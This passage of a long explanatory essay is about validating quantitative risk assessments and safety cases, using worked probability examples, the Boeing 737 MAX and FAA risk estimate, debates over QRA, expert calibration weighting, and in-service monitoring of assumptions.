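
If the 100 towns are close together, the same count means much less. In the extreme case, any earthquake that shakes one town above its mapped level does the same to all the others. If the map is correct, there is then a 10% chance of 100 exceedances and a 90% chance of none, so the towns provide no more evidence than one town would. Real regions are between this extreme and full independence, so researchers have to estimate how strongly shaking in nearby places is correlated before they can tell whether a few exceedances are surprising.

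The size of an exceedance also matters. The calculations behind a map usually give a curve for each place, with lower probabilities for stronger shaking. Shaking expected once in 10,000 years has a 0.5% chance of occurring in 50 years. Among 100 independent towns, one could well experience such shaking in that time, but five would cast serious doubt on the map.

The map could predict the right total number of exceedances and still put the danger in the wrong places, just as a model can predict the right total number of leaks but too few at some plants. Researchers can check for this by testing each region separately, but each test is then weaker because it covers fewer towns.

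### Why sound parts can make an unsound whole

The leak model from the first section multiplies three numbers: 0.01 leaks per plant-year, a 1% chance that isolation fails, and a 10% chance of ignition when it does. Even if engineers test each number against good records and confirm it, the accident frequency can still be wrong if isolation failure and ignition have a common cause. A large leak, for example, may damage the isolation valve and also spread gas to more sources of ignition.

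| Leak | Share of leaks | Isolation fails | Gas ignites | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.025% |
| Large | 10% | 5.5% | 55% | 3.0% |
| All | 100% | 1% | 10% | 0.33% |

Isolation fails in 1% of all leaks and gas ignites in 10%, just as the engineers found. If the two were independent, both would happen in 0.1% of leaks. In this example they happen together in 0.33%, which gives 3.3 accidents per 100,000 plant-years instead of one. The plant therefore exceeds the regulator's limit of two, even though every component passed its test. The engineers measured ignition across all leaks, but the accident rate depends on the chance of ignition when isolation fails, which is about 33%.

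The remedy is to test the combination, but the company in the earlier example would probably see no isolation failures in ten years. It could look for causes the two failures share, such as leak size, and collect data on each leak size separately, although this only helps with causes somebody has thought of.

Analysts can also assume too much dependence. In the Norwegian simulator, the seven crews that started emergency cooling too late to save the steam generators all started it before the core would have been damaged. Most analysis teams had followed common practice and assumed that failing the first task made failing the second more likely, and many overestimated the chance of the second failure. However, seven crews is a small sample. If the true chance of a second failure were 20%, all seven would still have a 21% chance of succeeding.

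Missing scenarios are harder to detect, because nobody tests a number that the model does not contain. The leak model, for example, omits ignition before the valve closes. If this happens in one in 1,000 isolated leaks, the accident frequency is almost double what the model predicts. More data on the model's three numbers would make them more precise but would not reveal the omission.

The faulty water-level readings in Norway are a realistic example. Suppose a risk model included only the basic version of the emergency and gave crews a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to start the cooling in time. Ten successes in ten runs would be consistent with that figure. If the readings fail in one such emergency out of 100, and crews then fail seven times in ten, the missing scenario adds 7 in 1,000 to the failure probability. The true probability would be about eight times the model's, and further runs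 of the basic version would never reveal the error.

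## Safety decisions that rested on untested models

The simulator study in Norway exposed a weak assumption about operators by observing real crews as they dealt with faulty instruments. Most risk models are never checked this way. Comparing an assessment with operating experience, or having a second team repeat it, also takes data or money, and few people seem to do either.

### How often anyone checks

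Goerlandt and colleagues reviewed theoretical, methodological and empirical work on QRA to find out how researchers define validity, which features of an assessment help someone validate it, and what evidence there is that QRA does what people claim it does. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* examined 151 *Safety Science* articles published between 2010 and 2019 and recorded whether and how researchers had tried to validate the individual models in them.

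The study found no detectable relationship between how often authors considered validation and the industry, the country, the type of model or the stage of the system's life. With 151 articles divided among so many categories, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but it would probably have detected a large one.

A thesis on the same subject, *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, concludes that validation is not common practice among researchers, and that practitioners find it difficult because they have no clear guidance on how to do it. As guidance, it offers 15 tests for one hazard analysis technique. Experts in the technique liked the tests when interviewed, but according to the thesis, it is not yet known whether they work in practice.

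An untested model may be right, so none of this shows that skipping validation leads to accidents. In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, an untested assumption about how pilots would behave was wrong. That assumption supported both the design of the aircraft and, after the first crash, the American regulator's decision to let it keep flying.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to pitch the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, and a falsely high reading from that sensor could make it push the nose down. The pilots could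 stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading continued, MCAS would start again five seconds later.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing classified unintended activation in normal flight as "major". This rating, more serious than "minor" but less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", meant that the event was unlikely and might leave the crew with less control or more work. The classification determines how much protection the design must have. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explains in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing did not rate the hazard seriously enough to require a second sensor.

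Boeing could call the hazard "major" only because it expected pilots to deal with it. It assumed that they would readily notice the problem and counter it with normal control movements, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately re-trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the control column, and follow the memorised emergency procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its aircraft models, and they were consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

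In an event tree, the crash frequency is the frequency of false activations multiplied by the probability that the crew fails to respond. Boeing's classification depended on that probability being very small.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would produce. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. But Boeing wanted to know how pilots would respond whatever the cause, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor. In a real aircraft, the same false reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. An airline crew would therefore have to recognise several problems at once, rather than the single problem the test pilots faced.

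The Norwegian researchers had avoided this error by also running a complex version of each emergency, whereas Boeing had run only the equivalent of the basic version.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. One sensor was reading about 20 degrees too high. In the last six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew fully countered all but the last few. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people. That crew used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. Judging by the flight data, the switches were later back in their normal position, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

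On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a third crew had met the same fault and survived. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew then flew on, trimming manually. The NTSB found that each of the three crews had responded differently, and none had responded as Boeing assumed.

### What a reviewer could have known before the crashes

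The House Committee's Democratic staff found several warnings in Boeing's records. In late 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance indicates that pilots should recognise and react to a runaway stabilizer in four seconds. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Six months later, another asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so on either of the flights that crashed.

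Such warnings are easy to overinterpret. The committee had about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and it knew what it was looking for. Engineers on any large project raise concerns that turn out to be groundless, and those emails attract no attention because no accident follows. One slow response in a simulator is also a very poor basis for estimating how often pilots would fail.

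But a reviewer in 2016 could have found the weakness without seeing any of these emails. The design documents would have shown that MCAS relied on one sensor. Those sensors are mounted outside the aircraft near its nose, where birds and airport equipment hit them. The committee cites Bloomberg's count of at least 140 cases of such damage on American aircraft since the early 1990s. Bloomberg did the count after the crashes, but the reports of earlier damage were already available. 140 cases is a small number for so many flights, but it is enough to make a false reading almost certain somewhere in a fleet of thousands. The reviewer could then have asked what else the pilots would see and hear when a sensor failed, and whether anyone had tested their response under all those conditions at once.

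A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry also gave the reviewer a general reason to doubt assumptions about pilots. It reported that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the qualitative methods were not very satisfactory. It recommended improving the way manufacturers validated their assumptions about how people respond to failures. Boeing was still using guidance from 1988.

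Boeing could have run the missing test fairly cheaply by putting ten ordinary airline crews in a simulator with a false sensor reading and every alert it causes. If half of all crews would fail, the chance that all ten would succeed is 0.1%. If one in ten would fail, the chance is 35%, so the test might have missed the problem. Ten successes would not have confirmed a failure rate as low as one in 100, but the crashes suggest that the true rate was high enough to give the test a good chance of revealing the problem.

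Boeing had an obvious occasion to run such a test in March 2016, when it extended MCAS to lower speeds and gave it more authority over the stabilizer. Pilots reassessed the hazard in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the hazard classification. But according to a presentation Boeing gave the FAA after the first crash, the company had completed its analysis of single and multiple failures before the change and did not repeat it. The engineers had identified the false sensor reading as a possible failure but had not analysed it, "per Engineering judgment". They had also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one. In June 2016, a test pilot noticed MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft, and an engineer asked for an investigation. Boeing's experts concluded that crews could manage the problem with familiar techniques.

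Boeing told the FAA that none of this had broken any rule, and a draft FAA review agreed. They may well have been right, because the rules let a manufacturer assume that pilots would respond correctly to a failure without first showing that they would do so in realistic conditions. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods for testing such assumptions and require manufacturers to use them.

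### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described what a false sensor reading could do and told pilots to use the existing procedure. On 3 December 2018 its engineers finished an estimate of the remaining risk. They used a method called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes in detail. The expected number of fatal accidents is

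(expected number of occurrences) × (probability that an occurrence leads to an accident) × (severity).

Here an occurrence is a false sensor reading that activates MCAS, and severity is the share of people on board who would die. The engineers assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. They calculated that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft could have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over its life, even with the directive in force. The House Committee puts the fleet's life at 30 years, which means one crash every two years. Good Morning America put the fleet's life at about 45 years.

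The FAA required a redesign, which it expected by July 2019, and let the aircraft fly in the meantime. Its forecast of 15 crashes implied about a 2% chance of one in the seven months before the expected fix, because the forecast was for a fleet more than 12 times as large as the one then flying. Airlines had 387 of the aircraft by March 2019, and at the FAA's rate a fleet of that size would have a crash about every 25 years.

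That 2% depended on the assumption about pilots. The table keeps the frequency of false activations the same and changes only the share of crews who fail to respond.

| Crews who fail | Average time between crashes for 387 aircraft | Chance of a crash in seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 25 years | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.5 years | 21% |
| 1 in 2 | 6 months | 69% |

An official who had seen the whole table would have had to decide which row to believe. There was some evidence in the Lion Air aircraft's flight recorder, which held data from two flights with false activations, one of which had crashed. If one crew in 100 fails, as the FAA assumed, the chance of at least one crash in two activations is 2%. On its own, one failure in two activations is compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate from just over 1% to almost 99%, so the FAA's figure was at the optimistic edge of that range.

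This check has weaknesses. Other crews might have handled a false activation without anyone learning of it, which would make the true failure rate lower. Nobody would have done the calculation without the crash, and a regulator that oversees many aircraft designs will sometimes see an unlucky one. The directive had also given pilots a description of the problem, which the Lion Air crews did not have, so one failure in 100 was not an absurd guess for crews with that warning.

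The estimate was still a guess, and the FAA had 14 weeks between it and the second crash to test some crews in a simulator. Simulators were available, and the FAA and Boeing had arranged to use them on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, to assess pilot training for the new version of MCAS. By then, two of the three known false activations had ended in a crash. If only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least two crashes in three activations would be about 0.03%.

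It is unclear who took the estimate into account. The engineers presented it to a review board in Seattle on 11 December, but the FAA would not tell the committee which of its senior officials knew of it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details. He defended relying on pilots until the fix was ready, saying that pilots are part of the system. In February 2019, he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off", which is hard to reconcile with the FAA's own forecast.

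### The National Academies' review

Congress ordered an independent review of the method in a December 2020 law prompted partly by the two crashes. The National Academies committee that did the review heard from FAA experts and from NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which have used PRA for much longer. The committee assessed the method in general and did not set out to recalculate the MAX estimate.

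Many of the National Academies committee's criticisms nevertheless apply to that estimate. The committee saw no apparent way for TARAM to assess how reliable pilots and other crew are in a particular situation, and recommended a broad effort to collect data on their performance. Most of the inputs had no stated uncertainty. Analysts sometimes varied one input at a time to see how much the result changed, but this was optional and they had no guidance on how far to vary it. The committee warned that the resulting uncertainty could be large enough to mislead decision-makers. It also learned that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method.

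The committee did not want a fixed level of risk at which the FAA must ground an aircraft. Only the head of the agency can make that decision, and TARAM is not meant to be the sole basis for it. Without a fixed level, there is room for judgement when an estimate is as doubtful as the one for the MAX. But nobody is obliged to act on an estimate, however high it is, so the committee thought it critical that the head of the FAA and senior staff see and understand the results.

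In its 13 recommendations, the committee never explicitly asks the FAA to compare its past estimates with what happened afterwards. The lifetime forecasts would be difficult to test because they assume that nobody repairs the fleet, whereas the FAA orders repairs. But TARAM also estimates the risk before a repair is complete, while aircraft are still flying with the fault. If the FAA had made 100 such estimates, each giving a 2% chance of a crash, it should have seen about two crashes. Eight or more would have a probability of only 0.1% if the estimates were right, and would show that they were too low on the whole, even though no single estimate could be proved wrong.

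Real estimates for most faults are probably far below 2%, so even 100 of them would add up to too few predicted crashes for a useful comparison. The FAA could instead check the earlier terms in the formula, for example by comparing the number of sensor failures its engineers predicted with the number airlines reported. It could also check how often crews recovered from each kind of failure, if airlines reported recoveries as well as accidents.

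### Untestable, untested and ignored

"Untested model" can describe quite different failings, and the MAX had several of them. Boeing did not simulate the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor followed by false data from the other, because it considered the combination extremely improbable. It could not have confirmed such a small probability with any practical amount of flying before the aircraft entered service. Rasmussen's 1975 core melt estimate had the same problem. It makes little sense to blame a company for lacking evidence that nobody could have collected. In such cases, a reviewer can only ask what else supports the number, or whether the design needs to rely on it.

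Boeing could, however, have tested how pilots would respond to a single faulty sensor. It had the simulators and test pilots and was already running trials, so it only needed to add the alerts. Leaving them out was the clearest flaw in the original assessment and the one a reasonable reviewer was most likely to catch. A reviewer could have caught it without predicting a crash, by noticing that the classification depended on an assumption about how pilots would respond and that the trials omitted some of the conditions in which they would have to respond that way.

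Boeing recorded the 2012 simulator result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of having told the FAA about it. More testing would not have solved that problem. Michael Teal, the chief engineer on the MAX programme, said he learned of the result only in 2020, while preparing for an interview with the committee's staff. He added that he had always known a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. His remark overlooks the result's significance as evidence about whether pilots would intervene in time.

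The FAA's decision in December 2018 is harder to classify. The agency acted on its estimate by ordering a redesign, and an official who trusted the figure of one in 100 could defend a 2% risk over seven months, though many passengers might not have accepted it. The mistake was trusting that figure. The estimate came from a recognised method and was precise enough to look like a measured result, but it depended on the same untested belief about pilots that had led Boeing to rely on a single sensor.

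## What can support a model that cannot be tested against outcomes

The FAA could have used a simulator to test its assumption about pilots, but nobody can run a comparable test of a claim that a plant has one accident in 100,000 years. Engineers and regulators support such claims in other ways, such as peer review, deliberately pessimistic inputs and expert judgement. Some of them doubt that anyone should calculate these numbers.

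### The dispute over quantification

In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003), George Apostolakis defended QRA for ranking failures and exposing gaps in knowledge, rather than for its estimate of total risk. He wanted decisions to be "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based", meaning traditional requirements, such as backup equipment and safety margins, largely stay in force whatever the model predicts.

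One of his examples is an early QRA of the Space Shuttle's auxiliary power units. Engineers had identified 313 ways the units could fail and put 106 of them on a critical list. In the QRA, 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of those scenarios were not on the list. In another, a QRA of the Tooele incinerator for chemical weapons showed that vapour could build up and ignite in an airlock that fed a furnace. The engineers vented the airlock and limited how long anything could stay in it.

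The incinerator is the better example because engineers could check whether vapour collects in an airlock without relying on the model's numbers. The shuttle QRA also gave engineers two new scenarios to examine, but the 99% figure is reliable only if the model is.

Rae and colleagues reply that practitioners believe quantification helps but have no comparison group. Perhaps a careful search without numbers would also have found the problem with the airlock. Researchers could test this by giving similar teams the same plant to analyze, asking half to quantify the risks, and counting the distinct chains of causes each team finds. Rae and colleagues recommend this kind of count as a measure of how well a hazard analysis works.

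Keith Miller, a retired safety engineer, wants to drop QRA from safety cases. He had spent ten years developing and using QRA models when a building exploded at a plant he was responsible for. In *How I Became a Better Safety Engineer*, Miller (2022) explains that the building was used only for treating water and stood outside the area the models marked as risky. A fault in another vessel had let liquid hydrocarbons into the water, and a heater ignited the vapour. He considers QRA a root cause of the accident because it had focused attention on the areas with the most equipment. Looking back over his projects, he could not think of anything he had learned from QRA.

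*Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong* (Miller, 2018) sets out his technical objections. Most recorded leaks are small and come from worn seals and poor fittings, whereas major accidents usually begin with large releases that have other causes. Averages can also mislead. If brittle fracture is possible at only 1% of installations, a rate averaged over all of them is a hundred times too low for the ones where it can happen.

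Miller also rejects the common argument that QRA is good enough for comparing options. If one option has a risk of 5 ± 1 and another 4 ± 1, the difference could be from −1 to 3, so the analyst cannot be sure which is safer. He is right when the errors are independent. When the errors are shared, the analyst can still pick the safer option, but the errors distort the size of the benefit, which matters when comparing it with the cost.

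Miller would replace quantitative risk assessment (QRA) with a "well-reasoned argument" that covers the hazards, their causes and the safeguards, and explains why further measures would be unreasonable. He reports that the British offshore regulations stopped requiring QRA in 2005 and that regulators have accepted his safety cases without it. In *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP* (Miller, 2019), he adds that he learned more about explosions from detailed simulations of a few gas clouds than from QRA, at a similar cost.

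This evidence has the same weakness as the evidence for QRA. It is one engineer's experience, with no comparison group, and a regulator's approval does not show that a plant will have fewer accidents. His method also relies on unwritten probabilities, because engineers must judge that failures are rare and independent before they dismiss scenarios that need two of them at once. Boeing's engineers used "engineering judgment" to leave a false sensor reading unanalysed, and a reviewer could at least have disputed a number. JPT's *Quantitative Risk Assessments Are Useful but Have Limitations* describes a similar mismatch between risks on paper and in practice, but proposes updating QRA instead of abandoning it.

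### Peer review

Apostolakis thought nobody should use a QRA's findings in a decision until independent experts had reviewed it. According to Rae and colleagues, the American nuclear industry's standard for PRAs is mainly meant to ensure that analysts document their work well enough for experts to review it. Deciding whether a PRA meets the standard still takes expert judgement.

Reviewers are good at finding contradictions. Rae and colleagues describe a report that called a hazard acceptable because of a safeguard, but the section it cited for details said the safeguard had been abandoned because of technical problems. Reviewers can also notice that a type of hazard is missing, if they know about it. Lindhout and Reniers (2017), in *Risk validation by the regulator in Seveso companies*, draw on Lindhout's 13 years as an inspector of major hazard sites in the Netherlands. He mainly found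 dangers that companies knew about but had ignored, probabilities with no evidence behind them, and no grounds for believing that the list of hazards was complete. His account cannot show how many hazards he missed.

A reviewer usually cannot tell whether a plausible number is correct. The seven experts on the Lewis review could not say whether the core melt estimate was too high or too low. Reviewers may also disagree about what is wrong. In a review of an American risk assessment of gluten in food, one expert found mostly basic documentation failures, while another found mostly questions on which competent people could differ. Rae and colleagues say there is limited evidence on how well expert review works.

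### Sensitivity analysis and pessimistic assumptions

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies a model's inputs to see how much the result changes. The leak model predicts one accident per 100,000 plant-years, and the regulator allows two. Tripling any one of its three inputs raises the prediction to three, and tripling all of them raises it to 27. The operator therefore needs good evidence for every input, but the analysis does not show whether any of them is wrong. It also cannot show that a scenario is missing, because the analyst can only vary what is in the model.

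Rae and colleagues rarely see a full sensitivity analysis in practice. They also worry that readers ignore the conditions attached to a result. An engineer may write that the risk is one in 100 million per year if the failure rates are right and the model is correct, but the reader may remember only the number.

Pessimistic inputs can give more assurance, provided the result is an overestimate. Rae and colleagues cite research on fire safety which found that assumptions meant to be conservative often were not. For example, an analyst who assumes that leaking gas always ignites immediately will count a fire for every leak, but may leave out a worse accident in which the gas builds up into a cloud before it ignites and explodes.

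Exaggerating one risk can also hide another. Suppose the leak model now includes the scenario it left out, in which gas ignites before the valve closes, and that this happens in one in 1,000 isolated leaks. To be cautious, an engineer assumes that gas ignites every time isolation fails, instead of one time in ten.

| Cause of accident | Best estimate per 100,000 plant-years | With the pessimistic assumption |
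|---|---|---|
| Isolation fails and gas ignites | 1 | 10 |
| Early ignition | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 11 |

Early ignition actually causes half of the accidents, but in the pessimistic model it causes only 9%. An engineer who relied on that model would probably spend the safety budget on better isolation. If someone then made early ignition a hundred times too likely in the model, isolation failures would look unimportant instead. Pessimistic inputs can therefore support a claim that the total risk is below a limit, but they make the model worse at ranking risks, which is the use of QRA that Apostolakis defended.

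### A second team's model

A second team that builds its own model can find more than a reviewer can, because it does not start from the first team's choices. Miller describes a study by Denmark's Risø National Laboratory in which six consultancies assessed the same chemical plant using identical information. For three of the plant's 11 systems, the highest risk estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest. When the teams then worked from more closely matched assumptions, the spread fell to a factor of about 100, except for one system where it was still 10,000.

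The initial disagreement is more useful to a regulator than the later agreement, because comparing the models can show which assumptions the result depends on. Rae and colleagues suggest that hiring several teams with different backgrounds might be a cost-effective way to learn about a system, even if the teams' totals differ widely. But the comparison cannot reveal an error that all the teams share.

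### A checklist of known flaws

Rae and colleagues compiled 78 specific flaws to help reviewers tell a good QRA from a bad one, and sorted them into levels by how badly each can undermine an assessment. They call this a maturity model. In principle, a single flaw is enough to hold an assessment at that flaw's level.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | The record is too incomplete for anyone to judge the work |
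| 2. Invalid | Flaws in the analysis add far more uncertainty than there was about the risk itself |
| 3. Valid but inaccurate | Flaws add about as much uncertainty as there was about the risk |
| 4. Accurate but challengeable | Competent people can disagree because the data or the science is lacking |
| Ω. Ideal | Nobody can fault the assessment, which is impossible in practice |

One Level 2 flaw is a calculated frequency well below the frequency already observed. A reviewer can find it using only the existing record, as reviewers did in NASA's risk assessments for the Space Shuttle after the Challenger accident. Apostolakis mentions old studies that put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as one in 100,000 flights. NASA lost two in 113 flights, and the probability of this at the estimated rate was less than one in a million. A later QRA estimated between one loss in 230 flights and one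 in 76. This implies 0.5 to 1.5 expected losses in 113 flights, which is compatible with two.

Wrongly assuming that failures are independent is a Level 3 flaw, and Rae and colleagues consider mishandled dependence the most common error in probability calculations. In the most extreme example they have seen, analysts gave a mechanical containment system one chance in 10⁷² of failing when needed because they assumed that its twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. A one-in-a-million chance of failure for each bolt would give that figure. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell insists that analysts assess how failures depend on one another as well as how likely each one is.

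Another Level 3 flaw is failing to recommend checking the estimates and assumptions against observations where needed. An operator could have a carefully argued assessment and still never learn that its leak rate was wrong.

All but two of the 78 flaws appeared in at least one of nine published peer reviews, so the list describes mistakes that people really make. The test of completeness is much weaker, because Rae and colleagues added each new kind of flaw they found in their sources, so the list was bound to cover those sources. They call the maturity model a hypothesis and did not test whether assessments at higher levels make better predictions. An assessment could reach Level 4 and still be badly wrong for a reason that no reviewer had noticed.

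### Weighting experts by their calibration

When analysts cannot find a number in any record, they often ask experts to estimate it. Miller argues that a metallurgist can judge whether a fatigue crack is plausible but cannot judge its probability without data. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for identifying which experts' probabilities deserve trust. Before asking about the unknown quantity, the analyst asks "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not.

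For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in the long run. The analyst measures the mismatch over *n* questions as

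2*n* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*),

where *sᵢ* is the share of true answers that fell in interval *i* and *pᵢ* is the share that should have. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large, from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The analyst multiplies this by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

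Here are two imaginary experts who answered ten seed questions, with no cut-off applied.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each interval, from lowest to highest | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Mismatch | 1.5 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the total weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Expert B gave narrower ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, when only about one should have. Suppose A then estimates a 20% chance that leaking gas ignites, and B estimates 2%. The equal average is 11%, while the weighted average is almost 20%. In the leak model, using the weighted average instead of the equal one raises the accident frequency from about half the regulator's limit to almost exactly the limit.

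Cooke and his colleagues compared this weighting with equal weighting across dozens of expert panels, and it usually agreed better with the seed answers. Critics objected that the same questions had been used both to set the weights and to judge them, since some experts will do well by luck. Suppose ten experts are equally overconfident, and in the long run 30% of true answers fall outside each expert's ranges. The chance that at least one of them will miss no more than once in ten questions is still 80%. That expert would get a high weight without being any better than the others. In later comparisons, researchers set the weights with some of the seed questions and judged them on the rest. Performance weighting still tended to do better, but by a smaller margin.

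The method therefore seems better than treating all experts alike, at least for questions similar to the seed questions. But seed questions need known answers, so they are usually about fairly common events. An expert who can predict how often pumps leak may be much worse at predicting how often pressure vessels burst.

### Comparing risk studies with past accidents

A reviewer can check whether a plant's risk study covers the causes of accidents elsewhere, even if the plant itself has had no accidents. Rae and colleagues cite a study by Suokas and Pyy, who compared hazard analyses for several chemical plants with the accidents and incidents at those plants over the following years. The analyses had missed many of the hazards. They were best at identifying physical failures and worst with management and design problems.

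Moura, Beer and colleagues (2017) looked for recurring combinations of causes in 238 major accidents from industries including aviation, oil and nuclear power. They recorded which of 53 factors had contributed to each accident and used software to group similar accidents. Design failures contributed to 66% of the accidents, poor quality control to 61% and equipment failures to 55%. In one common pattern, a fault shut down the plant, and the operators focused on fixing the fault and restarting, without checking what else had changed.

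Moura and colleagues turned these patterns into a list of 66 questions for reviewers to ask about a risk study. A "no" points to a possible weakness. They also cite research on Norwegian offshore QRAs that found the estimated probability of a blowout took no account of human and organisational factors, although these were central to the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. The questions should help reviewers notice such omissions. But Moura and colleagues offer the list as an example. They do not report using it to score any risk studies, or show that studies with more "yes" answers are more accurate.

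The percentages are also easy to misread, because the data include only plants and vehicles that had major accidents. If 66% of plants without accidents have similar design failures, the figure is no evidence that those failures raise the risk. Miller similarly notes that accident records can show what share of plant explosions happened during start-up, but not how likely a plant is to explode while starting up.

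### Evidence that safety cases reduce harm

Evidence that operators who write safety cases have fewer accidents would offer some reassurance about a risk model that nobody can confirm directly. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, found little serious research on whether safety cases are worth the effort compared with other safety work. The main study of how effective safety cases are relied on published literature and interviews in which people assessed their own practices. Other publications describe large projects that used safety cases successfully, but Habli and colleagues consider them little more than detailed anecdotes.

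Better evidence would be hard to collect. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and researchers have no control groups and little funding. Even if accidents fell after a regulator began to require safety cases, the fall would be hard to interpret. After Piper Alpha, for example, platform operators also had new accident models and a recent disaster to learn from, so researchers could not tell from the accident rate alone how much the safety cases had contributed.

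Habli and colleagues point out that many practitioners value safety cases and that most other safety activities also lack good evidence of effectiveness, and they do not conclude that safety cases fail. But they take seriously the objection that writing a safety case can encourage confirmation bias, because engineers set out to show that their system is safe. Writing one also uses money and time that could go to other safety work, such as inspections or compliance with detailed technical standards. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with these alternatives, and to study how safety cases change what engineers do and whether accidents become less common.

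## Checking a safety case while the system is in service

Nobody knows whether writing safety cases reduces accidents, but an operator can check whether the numbers in its own case match what happens in service. Several industries have rules that require some version of this check, but not all versions test the risk model.

### What operators have to check

Nuclear operators in many countries carry out a full safety review about every ten years. Ten years at one reactor is far too short to test its core damage frequency, but it is long enough to collect data on pumps and valves and to see whether its flood estimates are out of date.

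IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, calls for a more direct comparison. Operators compare how often the plant needs the safety system, and how often the system fails, with the rates the designers assumed. If the designers expected a leak once a century and one occurs every ten years, the plant will have ten times as many accidents as predicted, even if the isolation system fails only as often as they assumed.

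Operators of British offshore oil and gas platforms must review the safety case "at least every five years", and whenever a material change could affect the prevention of major accidents (Stanley, 2026, *Safety Case Management in the United Kingdom Offshore Industry*). Between reviews, an independent expert checks the safety-critical equipment against written standards. One standard might require a valve to close within 30 seconds, and another might allow a shutdown system one failure in 1,000 demands. The expert can check the closing time with a stopwatch, but the failure rate is harder to check because an operator who tests a system monthly needs about 83 years to reach 1,000 tests. A company with 100 similar systems could pool their results and pass 1,000 tests within a year.

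Stanley, an engineer at Shell, argues that these checks do little to test the risk model. When operators revalidate a QRA, they typically reuse industry-wide leak rates, with little allowance for ageing equipment. A detector can also fail the week after an inspection. Maintenance records often do not match the parts in the QRA, and the model often contains far fewer safety-critical items than the platform's list, which he anecdotally estimates at around 9,000 for a typical platform. An operator could therefore have years of failure data but no easy way to compare them with its own predictions.

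UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, uses safety performance indicators to link measurements to the safety case. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it shows that a specific assumption in the safety case may no longer hold. The crash rate is a poor indicator for an assumption about detecting pedestrians, because a car can fail to detect many pedestrians without hitting any. Counting these detection failures tests the assumption directly and produces a result much sooner.

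### When an assumption fails

A safety case for an imaginary fleet of driverless cars assumes that the cars fail to detect one pedestrian in every 10,000 encounters. In the first year the fleet has 50,000 encounters, so the assumption predicts five failures, but the cars fail to detect 12 pedestrians. If the assumption were right, the chance of 12 or more failures would be about 0.5%.

That is strong evidence against the assumption, but the more indicators the operator watches, the more likely a false alarm becomes. With 100 indicators, each with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm in a year, there is about a 40% chance of at least one that year even if nothing is wrong. The operator therefore has to budget for some investigations that find nothing.

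An investigation should begin by checking the count. Engineers may have changed the definition of a miss during the year, or eight of the 12 misses may have happened at a single badly lit crossing. If one crossing accounts for that many, the evidence against the rate elsewhere is much weaker, though the people who use that crossing are still in danger.

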